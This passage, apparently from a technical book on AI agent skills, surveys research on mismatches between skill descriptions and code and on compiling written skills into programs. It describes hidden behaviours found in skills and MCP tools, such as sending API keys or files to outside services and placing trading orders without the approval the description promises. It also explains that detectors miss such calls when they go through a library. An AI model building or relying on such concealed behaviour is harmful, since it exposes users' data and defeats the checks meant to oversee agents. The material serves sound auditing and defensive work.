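One advantage of a written skill at this stage is that the agent may see the data, as it did on Tuesday when it found the telephone number in the notes. An agent that calls `redact` and gets back only a count would not see that number. The function could return a few sample rows from the columns it left alone, but this would put customers' personal data into the model's context, which the company may also want to avoid.

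## When a skill's description and its code disagree

A skill package that contains a script describes the same procedure twice, in SKILL.md and in the code. Many people read only SKILL.md because it is shorter, and an agent can run the script without opening it. If the two differ, both the person and the agent start with a wrong idea of what the script does.

Suppose the company keeps `redact` in a package, and different people have edited its instructions and script. The table shows three differences that could result, with type names from *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026).

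| Type | Text in SKILL.md | What the code does | What a reader of the text gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-promised | The script also removes telephone numbers from free-text columns | It overwrites only the listed columns | Expects clean notes |
| Semantically conflicting | The script saves the copy in a folder called `redacted` | It saves the copy next to the original | Looks for the file in the wrong place |
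| Under-promised | No mention of outside services | If a column is missing, it sends the first five rows to an error-tracking service | Expects the data to stay inside the company |

When an agent runs the script, the code determines the result, but SKILL.md can still affect what the agent reports. `redact` returns only a row count, so an agent that has read SKILL.md may wrongly tell the user that the telephone numbers in the notes are gone. An agent that writes its own script from SKILL.md may remove them.

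### Inconsistencies in 575 skills

Fan and colleagues collected 488 skills from GitHub, favoring popular repositories and taking at most three skills from each. They added 87 that people had written and reviewed for SkillsBench. Their tool, SkillAudit, examines a package without running it. Ordinary code checks features like dependencies and links, and a language model looks for conflicts in meaning. Two of the researchers reviewed the results, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies.

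About two thirds of the skills had at least one inconsistency (67.4% of those from GitHub and 64.4% of those from SkillsBench). Among the GitHub skills, 85.8% of packages with scripts or other resources had at least one, compared with 59.4% of text-only skills. Much of that gap probably comes from length, since the paper's figures imply about 4,100 lines per package with resources and 200 per text-only skill. Per thousand lines, the text-only skills had about six times as many inconsistencies.

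Fan and colleagues counted more than disagreements between text and code, so even a text-only skill can be inconsistent by their measure. Of the 1,182 findings, 357 are conflicts between documents or passages, and 391 are conflicts between the skill and its environment, such as a broken link. Only 434, just over a third, are conflicts between text and code. The two-thirds figure therefore overstates how often a skill's text misdescribes its code.

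Those 434 findings consist of 323 over-promises, 109 conflicts and 2 under-promises. The count of under-promises is low because SkillAudit leaves them out by default, as the researchers consider them mostly harmless.

The documentation for a skill that draws charts with the D3 library gives the library's version as 6 in one place and 7.9.0 in another. It requires the program to sort the data before drawing, so that the same data always produces the same chart, but the example code for bubble charts doesn't sort. It also requires a fixed number of steps and fixed starting positions for network diagrams, but the code enforces neither. Someone who had read only the documentation would wrongly expect repeated runs to produce identical charts.

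### What agents do with a flawed skill

To learn whether such flaws matter in practice, Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each around one confirmed inconsistency in a GitHub skill. The most direct solution to each task uses the flawed part of the skill, and the input is large enough that working without the skill takes more effort. The researchers also repaired each skill with as few changes as possible. Three models attempted each task three times with no skill, with the original skill and with the repaired one. Programs checked the output, and the score is the share of checks passed.

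| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Followed the flaw into failure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

Even a flawed skill was much better than none. The repair added a further 0.136 for Haiku but only 0.023 for DeepSeek.

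The last two columns compare each run on the original skill with a run of the same model on the repaired one. A run followed the flaw into failure if the agent failed a check connected with the flaw using the original skill but passed it using the repaired one. A run recovered if the agent used the flawed part and still passed the checks connected with it. In most of the remaining runs, the agent failed those checks with both versions, so the comparison can't show whether the flaw caused the failure.

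Agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, and in at least 93% for every model, so the models differed in what they did after reading. When DeepSeek followed a flaw, it lost about as much as Haiku did, but it followed flaws less than half as often.

DeepSeek worked around the flaw most often, and it also had the best score of the three models without a skill. Working around the flaw helped it succeed more often but made the skill's text a poorer guide to its actions. In the runs that recovered, agents spent an average of 12.3 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path. A reader of the skill might have predicted that detour, but not how the agent would recover.

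In the bubble chart case, a reader of the documentation expects the agent to run the example code and get a sorted chart, but the code doesn't sort. If the agent notices this and adds a sorting step, the result matches the documentation, although the agent has done the sorting that the documentation attributes to the code. If the agent delivers the code's output unchanged, the code predicts the result correctly and the documentation doesn't. So the better guide depends partly on the model, and the package contains no information about the model.

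Knowing which model is running helps somewhat with prediction. Someone who knows about a flaw and predicts that DeepSeek will recover would be right in 56% of these runs. No single prediction works well for Haiku, which failed by following the flaw in 30% of its runs, recovered in 27%, and failed with both versions in another 27%.

The type of flaw matters too. Over-promises accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent followed the flawed text and failed. With these flaws, Haiku followed the text and failed half the time, and DeepSeek did so 22% of the time. When text and code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs, probably because contradictions tend to cause visible problems, such as a file that isn't in the expected folder. The missing feature behind an over-promise can leave output that looks normal.

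The tasks steer agents toward the flaw, so the 97.1% doesn't estimate how often agents read skills in ordinary work. Some tasks had duplicate runs, and the difference between Haiku and Qwen depends on which runs are counted. The two models followed flaws 44 and 35 times under the rule used, but 34 and 35 times under another. DeepSeek followed flaws 18 times, well below both models under either rule. All three are fairly small or inexpensive models, and the experiment doesn't show whether stronger ones would recover more often.

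Repairs also had less predictable effects than the averages suggest. Haiku scored lower with the repaired skill on 9 of the 49 tasks, Qwen on 14 and DeepSeek on 6. Some of this is chance, since each score averages only three runs. But in 28 pairs of runs that failed with both versions, the run with the repaired skill scored 0.38 lower on average. These cases clustered in a few tasks, including one on PDF forms.

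### Behavior that the text leaves out

Other researchers study the cases that SkillAudit leaves out. An undisclosed operation is hard to notice because it may not appear in the trajectory either. For example, if a script sends five rows of customer data to an error-tracking service, the transfer may not appear in the agent's command or the script's output.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for security-relevant behavior in a skill's code that its SKILL.md file doesn't cover. "Description" here means that whole file. In one example, the text says the skill reads files and runs a fixed analysis, but the code also reads an API key (a password for an online service) and sends it to an outside address.

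The researchers first read 920 skills and sorted the security-relevant behavior they found into 11 categories, such as reading files, running commands and using the network. Their tool, SkillScope, searches a skill's code for calls in these categories, such as `os.getenv(`, which can read an API key, and `requests.post(`, which sends data. It then traces how data or control can pass between these calls and builds a graph of the calls and paths. GPT-5 compares this graph with SKILL.md and flags the skill if the text doesn't cover something the code uses or a way that data crosses a security boundary.

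A skill's description and code don't disagree just because the code is more detailed. If the text says the skill produces a summary report and the code writes that report to `output/report.json`, the researchers call the text a coarser description and treat the skill as consistent.

SkillScope checked 4,556 skills with code, from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community collections. Two researchers read every skill's text and code without seeing the tool's results. SkillScope flagged 487 skills, of which the reviewers confirmed 413, and it missed 15. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 84.8%, and its recall (the share of real cases found) was 96.5%. In 35 of the 74 false alarms, the tool mistook finer detail for undisclosed behavior.

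Undisclosed security-relevant behavior appeared in 9.4% of the skills, and another 24.3% had descriptions that were less detailed than their code. In just over half of the cases SkillScope caught, the code used credentials and sent them to an outside service. In 91 others, user input or local content could reach a system command, and the skill's text didn't mention it.

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) report a far higher rate. They compared the declared and actual capabilities of 49,943 skills from the registry of OpenClaw, an agent system, and found at least one deviation in 80.0% of them. They attribute 81.1% of the deviations to oversights by developers and 18.9% to hostile intent.

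Tools on MCP servers pose a harder problem, because the agent can see a tool's name, arguments and description but not its code. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well descriptions match the code on 10,240 servers. According to *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), about 13% of those servers had undocumented high-risk operations. The measurement didn't cover descriptions that promise more than the code does.

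Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, included over-promises and found that they were the most common type. They examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python and judged 1,907 tools inconsistent (9.9%). Over-promises made up 35.4% of these, and undeclared side effects 24.8%. Among their examples are:

- A tool that echoes a message also returns a secret key from the server's settings.
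- A tool for converting a local PDF uploads the file to an outside service.
- According to its description, a tool that places orders on an exchange asks the user for approval first, but the code submits the order directly.

An agent that calls the last tool may reasonably leave the confirmation to it, and then nobody approves the order. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. Shi and colleagues think some developers may not realize that the Python toolkit takes a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, and supplies none if that comment is missing.

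One detector has a language model judge each tool twice, first checking whether the description and code agree, then whether they disagree. If the answers differ, the model decides using a third prompt. On real tools that people had labeled, the first check alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its flags were wrong. The complete method reached 96.0% precision and 97.5% recall.

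That recall is probably too high for tools in general. The researchers tested the detector on 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools, although it passes about eight times as many tools as it flags. They found five missed mismatches among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, the detector missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed, and its recall over the whole collection would be about 83%. This correction is rough because it is based on only five cases.

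The published rates differ widely, largely because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | What they examined | What they counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 skills | Any deviation between declared and actual capabilities | 80.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | 575 skills | Conflicts within the package or with its environment | 67.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | 2,214 MCP servers | At least one tool with a wrong, vague or incomplete description | 35.0% |
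| Li and colleagues | 10,240 MCP servers | Undocumented high-risk operations | About 13% |
| He and colleagues | 4,556 skills with code | Undisclosed security-relevant behavior | 9.4% |

If He and colleagues had also counted coarser descriptions, their rate would have been 33.7%. Where a skill comes from may matter more to someone choosing one than the average rate. Shi and colleagues found that 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools, so finding one inconsistent tool on a server is a reason to check the others.

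### How SkillConsist matches text with code

SkillScope looks for one kind of mismatch, while *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding all three. The paper starts from two difficulties. First, file types don't separate claims from behavior. The SKILL.md instruction "run the script and upload the result" is part of what the skill does, while a sample command may only illustrate a supported option. Second, a single claim can correspond to several steps of code.

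A language model first breaks the package into records. Each record contains a condition, the object affected, the effect and the location in the source, and the model labels it as claimed behavior, actual behavior or both. Program analysis and some controlled runs add more records of actual behavior.

SkillConsist then links the records into two graphs, one for claims and one for behavior. It links two records if, for example, one produces what the other needs. In `redact`, the records for reading the file, overwriting the columns and saving the copy would form a chain.

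Next, for each claim, SkillConsist searches the behavior graph for a record about the same object. It adds linked records until the group covers all of the claim's conditions, inputs and results, so the single claim "saves a redacted copy" can match the whole chain of three. The method then searches in the other direction, from behavior to claims, but only for behavior that someone can trigger by using the skill and that has an effect outside it.

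For the package at the start of this section, SkillConsist would match the claim about the `redacted` folder to the saving step and find that the two locations conflict. It would find no code for the claim about telephone numbers in free-text columns, and no claim that covers the upload to the error-tracking service. SkillConsist reports something as missing only after it has searched every place where the match could be. If it doesn't finish that search, it marks the case as unknown and reports nothing.

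Meng and colleagues tested SkillConsist on 633 skills: the 500 most downloaded on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and 133 from a benchmark of attacks that work through skill files. Reviewers found 319 of the 633 inconsistent, including 259 of the 500 from ClawHub. SkillConsist identified inconsistent skills with 86.9% precision and 89.0% recall. It was much less accurate at locating specific mismatches. Only 67.6% of its findings were valid, and they covered 58.1% of the 442 mismatches that the reviewers had marked.

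Without the requirement to finish the search, the number of findings rose from 858 to 5,792, and 5,039 of those were false alarms. An unfinished search can easily make existing code look absent.

Meng and colleagues also ran an adapted version of SkillScope, which found fewer than 1% of the inconsistent ClawHub packages. SkillScope checks only for undisclosed security behavior, which helps explain the low rate. Across the whole benchmark, 41 of the 442 mismatches were undeclared behavior of any kind, while 218 were claims that the code didn't carry out. A clean result from SkillScope therefore shows little about whether a skill does what its text describes.

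### What the checks miss

SkillConsist missed 185 of the 442 mismatches, and in 160 of those cases it had already retrieved the necessary evidence but failed to connect the text with the code. SkillScope's rules rely on a list of specific calls, and in 14 of its 15 misses the code used a library or a helper function instead. For example, a call to OpenAI's library sends the user's API key to an outside service without the word `requests` appearing anywhere in the code.

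An author who wants to hide something can exploit this, but He and colleagues assume that authors don't try. Meng and colleagues tested whether inconsistencies help to find malicious skills. An existing scanner flagged 42 of the 84 malicious skills in the attack benchmark. Adding the skills whose inconsistencies a model had rated as medium or high risk raised the total to 53, leaving 31 undetected.

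These checks also examine published files, but an MCP server may run newer code on another company's machine. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 live servers and found that 380 had weaknesses in authentication, the step that verifies who is calling. Comparing text with code wouldn't test for this, since a server can describe its tools accurately and still let strangers use them.

Most checkers also look at one package at a time, so they could approve `redact` and `upload` separately and miss the earlier mistake of uploading the original file. Guo and colleagues' auditing system adds a stage that searches for dangerous chains of skills that may each be harmless alone.

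A skill can be correctly judged "consistent" even though its description omits something a reader needs to know. He and colleagues sorted the 1,106 skills with coarser descriptions by what the text omitted, and in 108 the omission involved saved state, cached data, settings or login sessions. They reasonably treat these omissions as no threat to security. But suppose a skill is described as looking up a customer's address, and its code keeps each answer for a day to save time. Someone who corrects an address and asks the agent for it a minute later will get the old one.

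## Turning written steps into code

The text and code in a skill package often disagree because people write and edit them separately. Several research groups generate the code from the text instead. A language model reads the written skill in advance and turns the order of its steps, its checks and its exact operations into a program. When an agent uses the skill, the program does those parts and calls a model only where the skill needs judgment. Liu and colleagues' reSolve reached a similar result by trial and error. Every package it kept contained an executable file.

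### Which steps can become code

A skill's author can also decide by hand which steps to turn into code. In *GENESIS*, Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026) describe a system of agents that write and test software for 5G radio networks. They treat the text of a SKILL.md file as guidance and accept that an agent may skip steps, reorder them or improvise. They put a step in a script if such deviations would be unacceptable or if the step never varies. In the SKILL.md file, they then instruct the agent to run the script with arguments in a fixed form.

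GENESIS also uses hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically before or after an agent's action, much like the redaction plugin described earlier. One kind blocks unsafe commands before they reach the radio equipment.

In repeated trials, GENESIS always succeeded in adding new network features, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 never did. But GENESIS also had specialist agents, a curated library of technical specifications and automated tests on real radios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work between text and scripts.

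*Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for dividing work between code and the model. Its system, SkillCompiler, turns an operation into a program if its inputs and outputs can take an explicit form, its procedure is clear, the agent can observe whether its preconditions hold, a separate check can confirm its result, and the available tools support it. The model handles everything else.

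Applied to the redaction skill, the rule gives roughly this division:

| Steps | Program or model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (find the file) | Model | The user may describe the file loosely |
| 3 (pick the columns) | Model | Whether `notes` holds personal data depends on what staff typed |
| 2 and 4 to 9 (copy the file, overwrite the columns) | Program | The inputs are a file and a list of columns, and code can check the copy |
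| 10 to 12 (compare row counts, save, report) | Program | Counting rows and writing a file need no judgment |

The boundary is less clear inside the `notes` column. A program can search for strings that look like telephone numbers, but it will miss an address written as "the blue house opposite the school".

Gao and colleagues found that 68% of the published skills they examined set out a sequence of steps or branches, and 77% recommended best practices. A program could often enforce the steps or branches, but much of the best-practice advice has no result that code can check.

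### How SIGIL compiles a skill

The compiler in *SIGIL* converts a whole written skill into a program. The paper's main example is a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. The skill requires an agent to check whether data includes protected health information. Before sending any of that information to an outside company, the agent must also check whether the company has signed a business associate agreement, a contract about protecting the data. In the example, a user asks for AI-generated summaries of patients' visits. An agent may read and understand the skill's rules but still send the data before checking.

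SIGIL starts by having a model extract the skill's requirements. For each one, the model records the passage it came from, when it applies, and whether the skill requires, permits or prohibits the behavior. The model also matches the tools the skill mentions with tools that exist, and sets reference material aside for the steps that need it. A model then checks the list against the original text for omissions, and SIGIL extracts any missing parts again.

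Next, the model arranges the requirements into a graph of 13 kinds of instruction. Four call a model, for example to choose between given options or write new text. Three run ordinary code, read something from an outside source, or cause an outside effect. Four control the order of execution, such as a branch or a loop. One hands a whole subtask to an agent, and one ends the procedure. The graph is typed, so SIGIL can detect, for example, a step that expects a list but would receive a number.

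The graph for the HIPAA skill begins with a model call that labels the data as health information or not. If it is health information, the next instruction looks up the vendor's agreement in a registry, if one is available. If the agreement is valid, the graph branches to the sending step. Otherwise, it returns a value that reports a block. Once the data is labeled as health information, no path reaches the sending step without a valid agreement.

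The rule against putting health information in logs works the same way, because SIGIL can leave out any path from that data to a logging step. The skill also requires a healthcare review if the summaries influence clinical decisions. The program can set when this review happens and let the reviewing agent decide how to do it.

SIGIL then validates the graph. Ordinary code can check that types match, that each value exists before a step uses it, and that every named tool is available. A model judges whether the graph carries out the requirements correctly, since that depends partly on meaning. SIGIL repairs simple defects and sends the others back to the model. If errors remain after a set number of rounds, compilation fails.

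Finally, SIGIL translates the graph into Jac, a programming language that allows typed model calls alongside ordinary control flow. The translation follows fixed rules and uses no model, so the same graph always gives the same program. *SIGIL* calls the result a harness, although it serves only one skill.

A compiled program for the redaction skill might look like this in Python, where `ask_model` returns a list of column names:

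```python
def share(path):
    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    columns = ask_model("Which columns hold personal data?", table.head(20))
    result = redact(path, columns)
    if result.startswith("Error"):
        return result
    copy = path.replace(".csv", "_redacted.csv")
    if len(pd.read_csv(copy)) != len(table):
        return "Error: row counts differ"
    return upload(copy)
```

An agent that calls `share` can't skip the row-count comparison or upload the original by mistake, as the agent-written script did earlier. The program also prompts the model about the columns every time. But the model sees only the first 20 rows, so if the first telephone number in `notes` is in row 21, the model may leave `notes` off its list. If the model returns an empty list, `redact` changes nothing and the program sends the whole file.

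The HIPAA program has the same weakness. If the model doesn't label a visit summary as health information, the program skips the branch that looks up the agreement. *SIGIL* acknowledges that the program enforces the check and its place in the sequence but doesn't guarantee that the model identifies health information correctly.

### What the adherence scores measure

The researchers tested SIGIL on 11 public skills for work such as privacy compliance, security audits and clinical reports, where following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly. They wrote three tasks for each skill and ran each of the 33 tasks three times per configuration. The four runtime models, which carry out the tasks, were Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

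When the agents worked directly from SKILL.md, mean adherence ranged from 26.2% to 54.0% across the four models. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, it was 100% for all four. With programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol, it was between 96.4% and 100%.

An alternative is to keep the skill as text and improve the wording. GEPA does this automatically by running a skill, having a model reflect on what went wrong, and revising the instructions. It had 45 trials, with feedback on each requirement, to maximize the same adherence score used in the evaluation. It raised GPT-4o's mean adherence only from 32.6% to 37.2%. SkVM, which adapts a skill to a particular model and harness, scored 31.7%. With the compiled programs, GPT-4o scored 100%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and a newer model might respond better to improved wording.

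Llama's token use helps explain the low scores for SKILL.md. Not counting compilation, the compiled programs used 21% to 45% fewer tokens than SKILL.md with the other three models, but 2.13 times as many with Llama. When Llama read SKILL.md directly, it often stopped before the end of the procedure, and the program made it finish.

The scoring rules also lower the scores for SKILL.md. An agent fails every requirement it never reaches, and if it takes two steps in the wrong order, it can fail the requirements for both. These rules make sense for compliance work, where a check that comes too late may be worthless. They also help explain why even Opus 5 scored well below the roughly 70% in *Skill Coverage*.

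The perfect scores need more scrutiny. GPT-5 judged whether each requirement was met, using the task, the record of the run and the compiled program, so it could see which runs had a program. The researchers say that a requirement didn't earn credit just for appearing in the program, but the paper describes no comparison of GPT-5's verdicts with human ones. GPT-5 also drafted the list of requirements, which domain experts then corrected.

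A judge as error-prone as the one in *Skill Coverage* would wrongly fail some requirements even in flawless runs, so a mean of 100% over 396 runs is surprising. GPT-5 may have been a more accurate judge, or it may have relied on the program's structure, which is the same in every run of a skill.

The researchers also measured how the compilers handled each mandatory requirement. The shares below are averages over the 11 skills.

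| Compiling model | Built into the program's structure | Left as instructions to the runtime model | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% |

Even with the best compiler, about one requirement in six still depended on the runtime model following an instruction. The 83.7% also includes steps in which the program calls a model but can't control its answer. For those steps, the judge was supposed to assess the answer as well as the call.

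A score of 100% therefore implies that Llama-3.1-8B followed every remaining instruction and made every judgment acceptably, although this small model satisfied 26.2% of requirements when it read the skills directly. That is possible, since each call in a compiled program concerns a single step and is four to six times smaller than a call in the original setup. The tasks may also have been easy, or the judge lenient about answers. The result is good evidence that compiled programs perform the required steps in the right order, but weaker evidence that the models' answers within those steps were right.

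### Converting only part of a skill

Some systems convert much less of the skill. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) leaves each step in plain language and adds a few keywords such as `IF`, `GOTO` and `FORALL`. It includes `FORALL` because models told to do something for every item in a list often skip some. Ordinary software works through the list, so a reader can count on RunAgent to attempt every item. A model still decides whether an `IF` condition holds. If a step fails too many times, the system uses a model's direct answer instead so that the plan can continue.

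Shu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, convert only the connections between skills into code. Their system, MetaSkill, represents a job as a graph in which each node is a complete, unmodified skill. Ordinary software starts each skill after the skills it depends on have finished, and inserts their text output where the graph specifies. Each skill runs in a fresh context, and the skills share a folder of files.

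They propose three questions for deciding whether to make a relation executable:

- Must it hold across separate skills, rather than being open to reconsideration within one of them?
- Does it name something specific, such as a particular earlier step or its output?
- Can software determine whether the agent respected it, without judging the quality of the work?

"Start the slides after the analysis has finished" meets all three conditions. "Choose the strongest evidence" doesn't, so it stays in prose.

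Shu and colleagues tested MetaSkill on 20 tasks that each combine two to four skills and produce files such as documents, slides and videos. They wrote one plan per task and gave it to agents in three forms: a written procedure, a graph in the prompt for the agent to follow, and a graph that MetaSkill executed. They ran each form three times per task with each of two models. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the outputs in pairs, without labels showing which system had made each one. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, and 0.5 means no preference.

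| Model | Compared with | Preference for MetaSkill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Written procedure | 0.567 | 0.433 to 0.692 |
| GLM-5.2 | Graph in the prompt | 0.550 | 0.425 to 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Written procedure | 0.558 | 0.467 to 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Graph in the prompt | 0.658 | 0.575 to 0.742 |

All four estimates favor MetaSkill, but three of the intervals include 0.5, so the gain in quality is uncertain. Execution order was much more dependable. In the GLM-5.2 runs, all 264 planned skill runs finished, and none of the 282 dependencies was out of order. A scheduler that waits for each skill to finish should produce that result. Shu and colleagues don't report the same count for the written procedures, so the audit doesn't show how often agents would have broken the order without a scheduler.

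MetaSkill could make the company's upload skill wait for the redaction skill and receive the text "4812 rows written to customers_redacted.csv". But the original file and the redacted copy would both be in the shared folder, and the model running the upload skill would still choose which one to send.

SkillCompiler converts individual operations inside a skill into code. It learns its skills from practice tasks and revises them after failures, so it doesn't aim to reproduce an author's text. It breaks a task into operations. For each operation that meets its rule for conversion, it looks for a suitable program from earlier tasks or writes a new one. It runs each new program in an isolated environment first. If no program passes its checks, the model performs the operation.

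Yang and colleagues ran each learned skill three times on the same 100 mathematics problems, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last column again shows how many problems had mixed results across the three runs.

| Method | Correct answers | Problems with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 28.3% | 19% |
| Human-written skill | 28.3% | 13% |
| Text improved by GEPA | 58.0% | 23% |
| Text improved by SkillOpt | 64.7% | 32% |
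| SkillCompiler | 78.7% | 11% |

Improving the text worked much better here than in *SIGIL*'s test. GEPA doubled the share of correct answers, though this experiment measured answers and not whether the model followed a procedure. Results with improved text were less consistent between runs than results without a skill. This is partly to be expected, because a model that fails nearly every problem is very consistent. With the human-written skill, few problems had mixed results, but the figures imply that the model failed about two thirds of the problems all three times. SkillCompiler was more accurate than any of the text methods, and more consistent.

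A second test used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SkillCompiler succeeded in 98.3% of runs, and only 3.0% of the tasks had mixed results. About 87% of the agent's actions came from programs, though about 11% of the program calls failed. The agent scored only 44.8% on a measure of how often it repeated exactly the same sequence of actions, so someone could predict the outcome almost every time and still be wrong about the steps.

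When the researchers removed the component that supplies programs, success fell to 53.5%, below the 79.6% achieved by an agent with no skill. They treat the drop as a sign of how much the programs contribute. But the rest of the skill was presumably designed around the missing programs, which would make the drop a poor estimate of what code adds.

### Who checks the translation

In SIGIL, a model writes the list of requirements, and the validator compares the program with that list. If the model misreads a sentence in the skill, the list and the program can contain the same mistake and still match. *SIGIL* acknowledges that passing validation doesn't prove that the compiler understood the source. Experts reviewed the requirements used for scoring in the experiment, but SIGIL's ordinary process doesn't include human review. A person can still review the requirements, and the links from each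 one to its source passage make that easier. The reviewer needs to look for missing rules as well as wrong ones.

Another way to check a compiled program is to run it. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compile skills into programs from the text and the user's request alone, without seeing the task carried out. Of the 84 SkillsBench tasks they analyzed, a program failed visibly on 32 and returned a wrong answer without an error on 10 others. Half the attempts therefore went wrong, mainly because the programs relied on wrong guesses about details that become clear only during a run.

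After an agent has completed a task once, SkillCache compiles the skill and the record of that run into a mix of programs and written steps. Before anyone uses the result, ordinary software checks that the steps fit together and that the programs build, then replays the programs on the original inputs. Among candidates that had already passed the simpler checks, the replay changed the final version in 65 of 261 cases (25%) with Sonnet and 79 of 261 (30%) with Opus 4.8.

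The compiled skill consisted entirely of programs in 68% of cases with Sonnet and 51% with Opus. Many tasks may need no judgment once an agent has worked out how to do them, but a compiler can also hard-code a judgment from the first run. Three of Sonnet's compiled skills gave wrong answers when the researchers changed the input, because they contained fixed values that should have come from the request. These errors hadn't appeared in the replay because it used the original input.

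Suppose SkillCache compiled the redaction skill from Monday's run, in which the agent overwrote five columns and left `notes` alone. The compiler has instructions to keep the skill's requirements, so it should restore the row count that the agent skipped. But if it treats the five column names as fixed, the program will pass its replay on Monday's file and then leave telephone numbers in the `notes` column of every later file. Tuesday's agent caught the problem by looking at a few rows, which the program would not do.

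When a compiled program fails visibly, SkillCache gives that one step back to the model, with the error and the program's source. This happened in 11 of 481 runs that repeated the original request. The model can also consult the original skill, which SkillCache keeps unchanged. A program that finishes with a wrong answer doesn't trigger this fallback.

Ordinary tests can catch some of these errors if they use new inputs. Kassis and colleagues, whose library supplied six of the 11 skills in *SIGIL*'s test, require every skill with scripts to have a test suite. For the redaction skill, a useful suite would include a file with a telephone number in its notes, but someone has to think of that case.

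### When the written skill changes

Suppose the company adds a step to SKILL.md telling the agent to remove loyalty-card numbers. An agent that reads the file will see the new step in its next run, but a compiled program will keep following the old text until someone recompiles the skill. Until then, SKILL.md will include a step that the program doesn't perform. This will happen often, since most of the skills Gao and colleagues followed changed within a year.

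*SIGIL* cites the work of keeping a hand-written program up to date with its skill as one reason to compile automatically. Recompiling is easier than rewriting the program by hand. But *SIGIL* compiled each skill only once with each model, so we don't know how much a second attempt would differ from the first. If someone edits one sentence of the skill and recompiles it, the model might also encode an unrelated requirement differently. A careful company would therefore have to review the whole program again, or at least compare the new graph with the old one.

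The compiler in *SkillSmith* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *Harness²*) guards against outdated programs by computing a hash of the package, a short code that changes if any file changes. A compiled version is valid only for the hash it came from, so even correcting a typo invalidates it. The compiled version also includes the original package, which an agent can search if the compiled part doesn't cover the task.

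A hash doesn't detect changes outside the package, such as a new format in an outside service. Ni and colleagues leave to future work the problem of retiring programs after the skill or its environment changes. A crash at least alerts someone, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill can also become outdated without leaving any error log.

Fewer changes require a new program if authors keep facts that may change in a separate file. In GENESIS, data files list the radios, phones and distances between them, so moving a phone to another room means editing one entry and none of the instructions. The company could likewise keep a file of column names that `redact` must always overwrite, and add `mobile` to it when the export system changes.

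Changes in meaning are harder to handle. If the registry of vendor agreements starts marking an agreement as valid even when it covers only billing data, the compiled HIPAA program will still read "valid" and send the visit summaries. An agent working from the written skill might notice a remark about billing in the registry's reply and stop, or it might ignore the remark.

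## Which form completes more tasks

The form of a skill that completes more tasks can be harder to predict. Suppose the `redact` function handles the same 70 of 100 files correctly every time, while an agent following the twelve written steps handles 80 correctly, but a different 80 on each attempt. The company might prefer the function, because once it knows which 30 files fail, a person can do those by hand.

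Most experiments measure only the share of tasks completed. Code has done well when a strong model converts an existing written skill into code in advance. In *SIGIL*, for instance, agents passed 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points more of the SkillsBench checks with compiled programs than with the written skills, depending on the model. The results conflict when agents write the skills from their own experience.

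### An early comparison with no clear winner

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM), Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a web-browsing agent that learns from its past tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If so, the model extracts routines, called workflows, and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with placeholders. The agent then has these workflows in its context on later tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a map, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of the tasks with AWM and 15.0% without it.

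Each step of a workflow contains a sentence about the state of the page, a reason, and an action in code, such as a click on a particular button. To test whether code was the right notation, the researchers had a model rewrite the actions in English. They compared the two versions on Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each predicted action separately. GPT-4 got 45.1% of the steps right with code and 45.4% with English. It got every step right in 4.8% of tasks with code and 3.6% with English. The researchers saw no substantial difference, but in both versions the agent read the workflows rather than running them as programs.

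In another version, the agent could also call each workflow as a function. This raised the share of correct steps slightly, to 46.4%, but the agent called a workflow in only 18.5% of the tasks. The researchers took this as a sign that agents resist using newly added actions.

### Functions that have to pass a test

Three members of the AWM team later tried agent skill induction (ASI), a method that relies on callable functions (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025, *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*). In one example, a shop manager wants to know how many reviews mention the word "satisfied". The agent opens the marketing menu, clicks on the list of reviews, searches for the word and answers "2".

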